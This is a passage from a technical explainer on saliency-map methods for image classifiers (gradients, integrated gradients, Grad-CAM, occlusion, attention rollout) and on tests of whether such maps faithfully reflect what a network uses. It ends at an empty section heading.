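On photographs, raw gradient maps tend to look like scattered specks. Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures by altering the backward pass at each ReLU, the step that sets a unit's negative totals to zero. Call a unit's total *z*, and call the value that reaches the unit from the layer above during the backward pass *R*. The unit then passes on:

- in the plain gradient, *R* if *z* > 0, and otherwise 0
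- in guided backpropagation, *R* if *z* > 0 and *R* > 0, and otherwise 0

For example, suppose one pixel feeds two active units, A and B, each with a weight of 1, and the horse score is 3A − 2B. Brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01, so the pixel's gradient is 1. Guided backpropagation discards the −2 that arrives at B and gives the pixel a score of 3, which is no longer the rate at which the horse score changes.

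The maps also depend very little on which category the researcher asks about. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a test in which 43 people saw maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and had to say which kind each map was for. With guided backpropagation, they were right 44.44% of the time, no better than guessing. So a sharp outline of a horse in such a map is weak evidence that the outline matters to the "horse" score in particular.

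### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the specks come from gradients that fluctuate over tiny distances. They changed a picture so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and the gradients for a single pixel swung widely along the way, although the network's answer stayed correct throughout. Their remedy is to add random noise to the picture many times and average the maps:

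SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*x* + noise)

Here *M* is the gradient map, *n* is the number of noisy copies, and the noise for each pixel comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little further visible difference.

They judged this by eye because they knew of no accepted numerical test. But a smoother map may look more plausible without being closer to what the network uses. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods using 20 evaluation measures and found that SmoothGrad made maps more concentrated but did not substantially improve faithfulness. The noise SmoothGrad adds can also push pixels beyond the values possible in a real picture, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the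 remaining specks to these pixels.

Averaging does little to fix saturation. If the noise on each input of min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) has a standard deviation of 0.3, the sum drops below 1 in only about 1% of the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad gives roughly (0.01, 0.01).

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by looking at gradients over a longer distance. The researcher picks a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The program then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the picture, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel:

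IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

*F* is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over *m* small steps:

IGᵢ ≈ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × (1/*m*) Σₖ ∂*F*(*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ, for *k* = 1 to *m*

For min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), the inputs at position α are 1.5α and 0.5α, which sum to 2α. The output rises at a rate of 1 with either input until α reaches 0.5, and after that it is constant. Both gradients therefore average 0.5. The first input changed by 1.5 and is assigned 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while the second changed by 0.5 and is assigned 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

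The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly the difference between the output at (1.5, 0.5) and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)

Completeness holds because, at every point on the line, the output changes at a rate of Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ. Adding up these changes along the line gives the whole difference in output, and integrated gradients are the same changes summed separately for each pixel. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of −0.1, unlike a plain gradient of −0.1, means that the pixel lowered the output by a total of 0.1 along this line.

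Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the right value. They recommend checking the sum and using more steps if it is further off. For a translation network, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the pixels. A method that gave the whole difference to the top-left pixel would also be complete. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add further requirements. Among methods that follow a single path from the baseline, theirs is the only one that always treats two inputs equally when they play the same role in the function and have the same values. This is a good argument for using a straight line, but the researcher still has to choose the baseline.

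### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a layer inside a convolutional network instead of on the pixels. Each channel in the layer applies one set of weights at every position, so its activations form a small map of where in the picture it responded. Grad-CAM takes a weighted sum of these maps, with one weight per channel.

The program first computes the gradient of the category's score *y* with respect to every activation in the layer. The weight of channel *k* is the average of its gradients over all *Z* positions:

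*c*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

*A*ᵏᵢⱼ is the activation of channel *k* in row *i* and column *j*. The program then takes the weighted sum of the channels at each position and replaces negative results with zero:

*L*ᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ *c*ₖ*A*ᵏᵢⱼ)

Suppose there are two channels, with weights of 0.5 and −1. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and the map has a value of 1. Where the activations are 1 and 3, the sum is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and the map has a value of 0 because negative sums are set to 0. *Grad-CAM* justifies this step on the grounds that positions with negative sums probably belong to other categories, and reports that maps without it sometimes spread beyond the target object.

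Finally, the program enlarges the map to the size of the picture, which produces the smooth blobs in published Grad-CAM figures. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a widely used network, gives a map of only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Such a map can show that the horse's head matters more than its legs, but it can hardly show whether the eye matters more than the ear. Averaging the gradients also loses information, because a channel that raises the class score in one place and lowers it equally in another gets a weight of zero.

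### Covering parts of the picture

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered one portion of a picture at a time and recorded the classifier's output. This is called occlusion:

score of a region = *S*(whole picture) − *S*(picture with the region covered)

For the function min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), covering an input means setting it to zero. Covering the first input lowers the output by 0.5, to min(1, 0.5) = 0.5. Covering the second leaves the output at min(1, 1.5) = 1. Occlusion therefore gives (0.5, 0).

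The same function at the same point now has three sets of scores, and all of them are correct.

| Method | Scores for *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0) | How fast does the output change if one input changes very slightly? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) | How much of the output's rise from the baseline came with each input, if both grew together? |
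| Occlusion | (0.5, 0) | How far does the output fall if one input disappears and the other stays? |

Integrated gradients and occlusion give different maps for the AND and OR rules described earlier. AND can be written as *x*₁*x*₂ and OR as *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂, with both inputs equal to 1 when both features are present. In that case, integrated gradients from (0, 0) give (0.5, 0.5) for both rules. Occlusion gives (1, 1) for AND, because removing either feature changes the output to 0, and (0, 0) for OR, because the remaining feature keeps the output at 1. An occlusion map can therefore be blank where either of two features is enough to produce the network's answer.

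RISE, a method by Petsiuk and colleagues, covers many parts at once. The program multiplies the picture by a large number of random masks, which are 1 where the picture stays visible and 0 where it doesn't, and records the output each time:

score of part *i* = (1/(*Np*)) Σₙ *S*(*x* × *m*ₙ) × *m*ₙ(*i*)

*N* is the number of masks, *m*ₙ(*i*) is the value of mask *n* at part *i*, and *p* is the chance that a part is visible. With enough masks, this is the "Bubbles" score computed from the network's output instead of correct answers.

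If each input of min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) is visible half of the time, the four equally likely cases give outputs of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The average output is 1 when the first input is visible and 0.75 when the second is, compared with 0.625 overall. The second input now gets some credit because some masks hide only the first, and the second then raises the output from 0 to 0.5.

If the network never saw masked pictures in training, covering part of a picture can lower the score because the result is unfamiliar rather than because the hidden part was useful. Gradients computed at the original picture do not have this problem.

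### Attention weights and rollout

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and describes each one with a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention step gives each patch a weighted average of information from all the patches:

new information for patch *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

The list *v*ⱼ is what patch *j* has to offer, and the attention weight *a*ᵢⱼ is the share that patch *i* takes from it. The network works out these shares afresh for every picture by comparing two further lists, a "query" *q*ᵢ and a "key" *k*ⱼ, each of length *d*:

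*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₗ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₗ/√*d*)

The division makes the shares for each patch add up to 1. This way of turning any set of numbers into positive shares is called softmax. Many vision transformers also carry an extra list of numbers, the class token, which the last layer uses to compute the answer. The class token's weights over the patches can be used directly as a map of the picture.

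Such a map can mislead, because by the last layer each patch's list already contains information from other patches. Suppose there are two patches, A and B. In the first layer, A's list becomes half A and half B, while B's stays all B. In the last layer, the class token takes 0.8 from A's list and 0.2 from B's. The last layer's weight for A is four times its weight for B, but half of that 0.8 came from B, so the class token's mixture is 0.4 A and 0.6 B.

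Attention rollout does this bookkeeping through all *L* layers by multiplying their tables of weights:

rollout = *Ã*_L × … × *Ã*₂ × *Ã*₁, where *Ã* = ½*A* + ½*I*

*A* is a layer's table of attention weights, usually averaged over the layer's several sets of weights, called heads. *I* is the identity matrix, which represents the part of each patch's list that skips the attention step unchanged. Weighting the two equally is a convention, and in a real layer one may contribute much more than the other.

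Unlike a gradient map or a Grad-CAM map, attention weights are part of the network, so altering one while the network is running can change the answer. However, they describe only one step of the calculation, and a patch with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its *v*ⱼ is close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a related objection about an older kind of language network, in which words could also affect the output through a memory that bypassed the attention step. Raw attention and rollout also do not depend on the chosen output, so a photograph of a person riding a horse gets the same map for "horse" and "person".

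Convolutional networks can also have built-in attention. The appendix to *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* distinguishes "passive" maps, which are computed after the network has produced its answer, from "active" maps, which attention modules inside the network produce. One of the paper's networks, the Attention Branch Network, computes a map much like Grad-CAM's halfway through and uses it to weight the features passed to its later layers, so this map affects the network's answer, unlike a passive Grad-CAM map.

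### A network trained to draw the maps

Methods that cover or weight whole patches can't show anything finer than a patch, so many maps of transformers are blocky. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the explainer, to produce a map with a score for every pixel. They call the method Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA).

During training, the explainer scores the regions of a picture, and the program hides the highest-scoring regions from the classifier or adds them to a blank image. The training procedure adjusts the explainer, but not the classifier, so that the classifier's score falls quickly when these regions are hidden and rises quickly when they are added. Ranking regions is a discrete operation with no useful gradient, so Schinagl and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation during training. Once trained, the explainer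 needs only one pass per picture, with a few optional backward passes through the classifier to refine the result. Earlier methods with the same goal searched for the best ranking of patches separately for each picture, which is much slower.

AHA's maps follow the outlines of objects closely. These outlines call for some caution in comparisons with people, because the explainer is a vision network that has learned from many pictures. A crisp outline around a horse could partly reflect what the explainer has learned about horses rather than what the explained network uses. AHA should also do well on tests that delete pixels, since its training rewards that, so its faithfulness needs a different kind of test.

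### Choices that a study has to report

Researchers first choose which number represents the network's answer. Simonyan and colleagues distinguish a category's raw score from its probability, which comes from applying softmax to all the scores. The star-and-moon network's scores of 3.1 and 0.4 give "star" a probability of about 0.94. A pixel that raises both scores equally has a positive gradient for the star score but a gradient of zero for the star probability. If people had to choose between "star" and "moon", the difference between the two scores matches their task more closely than the star score alone. If people only had to say "dog", researchers can combine the probabilities of all the dog breeds before computing the map.

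Researchers must also say whether a map explains the network's own answer or the correct one. *Grad-CAM* includes a photograph of a dog and a cat, altered so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The maps for the dog and the cat still fell on the right animals, which the paper presents as a sign of robustness. Including these maps in a comparison with people would make the network seem more human-like than its behaviour was, because they explain answers it did not give. The *Passive Attention* appendix avoids this by always explaining the network's top answer.

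Integrated gradients and occlusion both need a baseline, which in occlusion fills the covered region. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for images, because it shows no object and the network's output for it is usually near zero. But a pixel that is black in the picture is the same in the baseline, so it always scores zero, and the method assigns almost no importance to a black horse. Sarpong and Commey call a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. They cite evidence that switching from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most scores.

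Their example is the AND function *x*₁*x*₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give (0.5, 0.5). With a baseline of (1, 0), they give (0, 1), because only the second input changes. Neither answer is wrong, and no baseline is neutral. One solution is to average over many baselines drawn from real pictures. This variant, called expected gradients, performed best overall in the benchmark by Klein and colleagues. Otherwise, a study should report its main result for at least two baselines. If people saw grey where parts of the picture were hidden, grey is an obvious baseline to include.

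Grad-CAM requires the researcher to choose a layer, usually the last convolutional one, where channels respond to whole parts of objects but still roughly preserve position. Earlier layers often give finer maps that distinguish categories less well. With attention weights, the researcher has to state which layer was used and how the heads were combined.

Gradients can be positive or negative, and a saliency map can keep the sign or use absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the gradients are negative for a dark ball on a bright background, because brightening the ball makes it harder to recognise, and positive for a white ball on a dark background. Absolute values treat the two balls alike, and in their experience gave clearer maps of ImageNet photographs. The sign is more informative with integrated gradients. In a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina,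 Sundararajan and colleagues found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores inside them, a difference that absolute values would have hidden. Human maps made from clicks contain no negative values, so a researcher who takes absolute values of the network's scores is comparing people's evidence for, say, a horse with the network's evidence both for and against it.

Scores for the three colours can also cancel out within a single pixel. If a pixel scores 0.5 for red and −0.5 for blue, adding them gives 0, while Simonyan and colleagues' rule gives 0.5.

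Resolution and smoothing can change a result as much as the method does. The *Passive Attention* appendix resizes all its maps to 100 by 100 pixels. For each method and type of human map, it tries a range of blurring widths and keeps the one with the highest average correlation over its 25 pictures. This compares the methods at their best widths and prevents a map from scoring worse just because it is speckled. But the appendix chooses the width on the same pictures it uses for the score, which tends to inflate the score. Choosing it on a separate set of pictures would avoid that.

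Studies should also report their software. The same researchers had to correct the public code they started from because it computed SmoothGrad's noise level incorrectly. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for such studies covers most of these choices, along with random seeds and the results of any checks. Their one-paragraph sample entry for a photograph classifier lists ResNet-50, the raw score of the predicted category, scores for single pixels, a blurred picture as the baseline, 200 steps, and an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps.

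### Open and closed models

Many commercial models run on the company's own computers and return only an answer, sometimes with a probability. Researchers can't study these models with any method that needs a backward pass or the network's internal values.

| Method | What the researcher needs | Work per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation | The weights | One forward and one backward pass |
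| SmoothGrad | The weights | About 50 forward and backward passes |
| Integrated gradients | The weights | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Grad-CAM | The weights and the activations of one layer | One forward and one partial backward pass |
| Attention weights, rollout | The attention weights of one layer or all of them | One forward pass |
| AHA | The weights, to train the explainer | One pass through the explainer |
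| Occlusion | The output score | One run per covered region, plus one for the whole picture |
| RISE | The output score | Often thousands of runs |

In principle, a researcher could estimate gradients on a closed model by changing one input number at a time. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a single map would take over 150,000 runs. Occlusion on a grid of 14 by 14 squares takes 197 runs, one for each square and one for the unaltered picture.

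If the model returns only a word, occlusion produces a very crude map, because covering any one square usually won't change the answer. Random masks still work, because the researcher can count right answers, as in "Bubbles".

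## Checking whether a saliency map reflects the network

Suppose people marked the head in a photograph of a horse, while a network's saliency map is high on the grass. This disagreement doesn't show whether the network uses the grass, or whether it uses the head and the saliency method produced a wrong map. Agreement doesn't show that the map is right either, because a method that traced the main object in every picture would match people well whatever the network did. Such a method would have highlighted the horse for the Fisher vector classifier and missed the copyright tag.

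A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network actually uses. It is plausible to the degree that it looks reasonable to people, whether or not it is faithful. Comparing a map with human data measures plausibility, so the comparison is evidence about the network only if researchers have other grounds for trusting the map. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty as a paradox, because checking an explanation requires knowing how the network works, but researchers want the explanation because they don't know that.

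### Heat maps and radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared how well saliency maps and radiologists locate signs of disease. According to Ridley's news report *Solving the 'black box'*, all seven methods they tried did consistently worse than the radiologists on ten common conditions. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest short on small abnormalities and on those with complex shapes. Its maps were more accurate when the network was more confident.

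These results have two possible explanations. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so a network could use the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung and the map would still show a broad blob. But the network might also recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that a doctor inserted to treat it, in which case a faithful map should miss the radiologists' marks. The maps are inadequate in either case for a doctor who wants to be shown the disease, but a researcher who wants to know whether the network reads X-rays as radiologists do would draw opposite conclusions from the two explanations.

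Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, criticise scoring saliency maps by whether they highlight the regions people expect. A network might detect a baseball bat from a hitter and a glove. A faithful map would then highlight the hitter and the glove and score badly. So this kind of scoring is least reliable when the network uses something unexpected, which is what saliency maps are supposed to reveal.

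Expert ratings have the same weakness. In *PulmoX-Net*, a study of a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for correctly classified X-rays. They rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average and judged that 95% fell at least partly on the expected region. A method that highlighted the expected region regardless of the network would have scored even higher.

### Randomising the network

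In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that need no human data. Both assume that a map of what a network has learned should change if the network has learned something else, or nothing.

In the parameter randomisation test, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the map. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient map consists of those weights, so new weights give a new map. Adebayo and colleagues randomised deep networks in stages, from the last layer back towards the pixels, and measured how similar each new map was to the original.

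The label randomisation test compares the saliency maps of two networks, one trained on correctly labelled pictures and the other on the same pictures with their labels shuffled. The networks trained on shuffled labels memorised them, reaching over 95% accuracy on their training pictures, but did no better than chance on new pictures. If the two networks' maps look the same, the saliency method can't be explaining the relationship between pictures and labels, because only the first network learned it.

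Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every layer was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in one map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the maps stayed similar to the originals, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

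The bird remains visible because integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its brightness. In MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on a black background, the background therefore scores zero in any network, trained or not, and the digit's shape appears in the map. A study that compares absolute values of integrated gradients with human data may partly be measuring whether people look at bright things.

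### The task as a confounder

In the workshop paper *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that saliency maps for trained and random networks may look alike because of the pictures used rather than a flaw in the saliency methods. An MNIST picture contains only a digit on a black background, so a trained network has to use the digit, and a random network's output also depends mainly on it. Correct maps for the two networks could therefore be similar. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have a similar effect.

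To remove this confounder, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from any map an untrained one produces. One task placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on one photograph, which always came from a fixed group of five categories. The trained network was about 77% accurate. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the relevant photograph, while those of a random network highlighted both. Plain gradients showed the same pattern. In another task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and guided backpropagation again gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks.

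Yona and Greenfeld conclude that guided backpropagation does respond to training, and that the randomisation tests may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Their evidence is mostly example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that the method never depends on the network.

The objection that guided backpropagation works on pairs of photographs matters less in comparisons with people, because these studies mostly use single photographs with one prominent object. On such photographs, the method gives nearly the same map before and after training, so even when its maps agree with human data, as they sometimes do, the agreement is not evidence about what the network learned.

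### Revised randomisation tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) gather several technical objections to the parameter test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Randomising only the last layers leaves the early layers intact, and their strong responses can still dominate the calculation, so even a faithful map might not change much. Taking absolute values discards information. The similarity measures also favour noisy methods, because noise lowers the correlation between two maps and the test counts a low correlation as sensitivity to the network.

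They propose two replacements. The smooth version begins with the early layers and averages each map over about 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps. With the noise reduced, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did worse than before, while guided backpropagation scored about the same. The largest difference between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another.

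The efficient version randomises all the layers at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

entropy = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the map's values in bin *i* of a histogram. If the values are split evenly between two bins, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69. If randomising the network then spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to log 4, or 1.39, and the score is 1.

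On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. No method was best across all datasets and networks, and in some cases Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. Randomizing the network changed every method's maps at least somewhat, so all the methods pass a test that checks only whether the map depends on the weights.

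Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test gave stable scores under small disturbances and different scores under large ones. The new versions were generally more reliable than the original, though often not by a significant margin. The efficient version can miss changes in a map because a histogram doesn't record where the values are. If the high scores moved from the horse's head to its legs, the entropy would stay the same.

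Randomisation tests are therefore useful for rejecting a method on a given set of pictures, but they are a poor basis for ranking the methods that remain. Even a clear pass is weak evidence that a method's maps are faithful, because a program that turned the weights into random speckles would also produce a different map for every network.

### Hiding the important parts

A more direct check is to hide the regions with high scores and see whether the network's output falls. In a deletion test, a program hides the highest-scoring part of the picture, then the next highest, and so on, and records the output at each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the highest-scoring parts first. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion.

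It helps to run the deletion in both directions, once starting with the most important parts and once with the least important. One summary is the average gap between the two:

gap = mean of (accuracy with least important parts hidden − accuracy with most important parts hidden) / (accuracy on whole pictures − accuracy on fully hidden pictures)

Suppose a network is right on 90% of whole pictures and 10% of fully hidden ones. When a program hides the most important 10%, 20% and 30% of each picture, accuracy falls to 50%, 30% and 20%. When it hides the least important parts instead, accuracy is 90%, 80% and 70%. The average difference is about 47 percentage points. Dividing by the 80 points between 90% and 10% gives a gap of 0.58.

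As with occlusion, accuracy may fall only because the holes are unfamiliar to the network. Filling a hole with colours from the surrounding area looks more natural but can leave information behind. For example, if the map follows a horse's outline precisely, the hole will have the same outline.

### Retraining on the hidden pictures

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher hides the highest-scoring parts of every picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures, and measures its accuracy. Pictures with holes are no longer unlike the network's training data, so if its accuracy is still low, the hidden parts must have carried the information it needed. Many popular saliency methods did no better on this test than random maps.

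Cai and colleagues argue that this result partly reflects a flaw in the test. Because the test involves retraining, it measures what any network could use, whereas a saliency map is meant to show what one particular network uses. For example, if a classifier recognises horses only by a copyright tag, a perfectly faithful map will highlight the tag. Once the test removes the tag, a new network can learn to recognise the horse instead. Accuracy then stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

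Negative saliency scores make the problem worse. ROAR removes the parts of the picture with the highest scores first, so the parts with strongly negative scores remain, and these can be informative. Suppose the star-and-moon network has scores of 3.1 for "star" and 0.4 for "moon", and a feature raises the star score by 0.2 and the moon score by 0.5. The feature is evidence for a star, but it is stronger evidence for a moon, so it lowers the probability of "star" from about 0.94 to 0.92. A map of the probability therefore gives the feature a negative score. ROAR leaves it in the picture, and the new network can learn from it.

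Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the highest-scoring parts and hiding everything else. In one example with integrated gradients, hiding 90% of each picture this way gave an accuracy over 20% higher than ROAR's, which suggests that integrated gradients had found useful features. They also propose retraining only the network's last layer, to save time and stay closer to the original network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the usual training time, this was about 100 times faster than full retraining.

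This answers the objection about leftover information, but a map of edges might also do well on the full retraining version. A new network could learn to recognise horses from their outlines, even if the original network had relied on the tag. Retraining only the last layer reduces this risk because the earlier layers still extract the features the original network learned. But those layers may respond to the horse's outline even if the original last layer didn't use it.

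### Adversarial information masking

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, try to avoid both holes and retraining. They make an adversarial copy of the whole picture by changing every pixel very slightly in the directions that most increase the network's error. Then they run the deletion test in both directions, replacing a region with the same region of the adversarial copy instead of hiding it. The picture looks almost unchanged to a person, but the network's accuracy should drop if the region matters to it.

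They also include random maps to check the masking technique itself. A random map contains no information about the network, so hiding its "most important" parts should do the same damage, on average, as hiding its "least important" parts. Any gap between the two comes from the masking technique. Adversarial masking generally left a smaller gap than grey squares or filled-in colours did, across images, sound recordings and brain signals. This check takes little extra work, and any deletion test could include it.

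The choice of masking also changed which saliency method ranked best. On images, Grad-CAM ranked best with black squares and with filled-in colours, while a smoothed variant of it ranked best with adversarial masking. Hsieh and colleagues compared how consistently each masking technique ranked the saliency methods when the direction of deletion changed. Adversarial masking was the most consistent in 30 of 48 settings, but on images it led in only five of nine, against four for filled-in colours, so its advantage for vision is modest so far.

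The test also may not measure how much a region contributes to the network's normal answers, because a network can be highly sensitive to tiny, carefully chosen changes in a region that contributes little to them. In Hsieh and colleagues' image examples, the plain gradient was the least faithful method, even though the test uses gradients to make the adversarial copy and so might be expected to favour gradient maps.

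Deletion scores need to be checked against another measure of faithfulness, because the choice of measure may change which saliency method ranks best. Klein and colleagues compared how eleven such measures, including deletion and insertion, ranked the same saliency methods on images. For expected gradients, the measures always agreed significantly better than random rankings would. For integrated gradients, they did so in a third of the settings, and for occlusion, in none.

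### Networks with a known strategy

Researchers can avoid the paradox by deciding in advance what the network will use. Kim and colleagues built small black pictures that could contain three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They chose a rule, labelled the pictures by it, and trained a network on them. Then they tested the network on new pictures of each combination of objects to confirm that it followed the rule. A correct saliency map has to highlight the objects the rule depends on and no others.

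Two of their seven rules depend on a single object, such as the large box. The other five are more complex. One is the AND rule applied to the two boxes. In another, the answer depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

Kim and colleagues scored ten methods by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map and the correct region divided by the total area the two cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. They counted a score above 0.5 as correct. On the simple rules, most methods did reasonably well on average, though all of them failed in some cases, and scores tended to be lower for pictures with more irrelevant objects. On the complex rules, no method reached 0.5 on average. Maps often highlighted objects that didn't matter, and networks with different rules produced maps that looked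 alike. The pattern was similar for deeper networks, and the worst scores were lower when the pictures had natural backgrounds.

Saliency maps can fail to show how a network combines features, partly because of their format. Under the AND rule, the answer can be 0 because a box is missing, and a missing box has no pixels to highlight. Kim and colleagues reasonably treat an empty map as correct in that case, but a researcher can't learn from an empty map what was missing.

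The pictures are far simpler than photographs, so the scores can't be transferred directly to a network trained on ImageNet. But if a method can't find two white boxes on a black background, researchers need strong independent evidence before trusting the map it produces for a photograph of a horse.

### What complete methods cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some failures occur however well a method is implemented. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

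One input is enough to show the idea. Suppose its value in the picture is 1 and its baseline is 0. Completeness then forces its score to be *f*(1) − *f*(0). Consider three networks whose outputs follow straight lines between these points:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Behaviour close to 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Rises with the input | 0 |
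| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Falls as the input rises | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the input | 0 |

All three get a score of zero, so a reader can't tell from the score whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The theorem extends this to any two kinds of behaviour near the picture. Suppose a researcher wants a rule that uses only the scores to decide whether a network responds to a copyright tag. Sensitivity is the chance that the rule flags a network that does respond, and specificity is the chance that it clears a network that doesn't, each taken for the network on which the rule does worst. Then

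specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the rule flags every responsive network with a probability of at least 0.8, it also flags at least one unresponsive network with a probability of at least 0.8. Flagging networks at random, without computing any map, achieves the same trade-off between correct and false flags.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its value in the picture, and that the baseline extends beyond the range of changes the researcher is asking about. A black baseline usually does. The second is that the possible networks are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the picture with piecewise linear behaviour further away. ReLU networks of moderate size can do that.

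The theorem shows that there is no guarantee across all such networks, but it doesn't show that integrated gradients are wrong for a particular trained network, which may be much better behaved than the ones in the proof. For a simple family of functions, *axⁿ* − *x* with a random *a*, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on eight datasets and used the scores to predict how the output would respond to changes in single inputs. Predictions from integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad could do better on simple tables of data, but were also close to guessing on images.

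The image experiment changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10% of its range. Comparisons with people concern whole regions, and hiding a region such as a horse's head is a much larger change. The theorem also covers groups of inputs, but the experiment gives little evidence of how often maps of regions mislead in practice.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which these methods give the right answer. It also doesn't apply to sufficiently small changes, for which the plain gradient is reliable because it measures exactly their effect. Researchers can also always make the change they care about and run the network again, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the question is precise. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation fall outside the theorem too, because they aren't complete, but that is no evidence in their favour.

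*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of correlated features can be both faithful and stable, because equally accurate models can rely on different members of a correlated group. Neighbouring pixels are usually correlated in this way. If two training runs produce networks that use different parts of the horse, faithful maps must differ between them, and a map that stays the same is wrong for at least one. Differences in maps between training runs are therefore not always a fault in the saliency method, and a study that makes a claim about a network design should test several trained copies.

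### A sequence of checks

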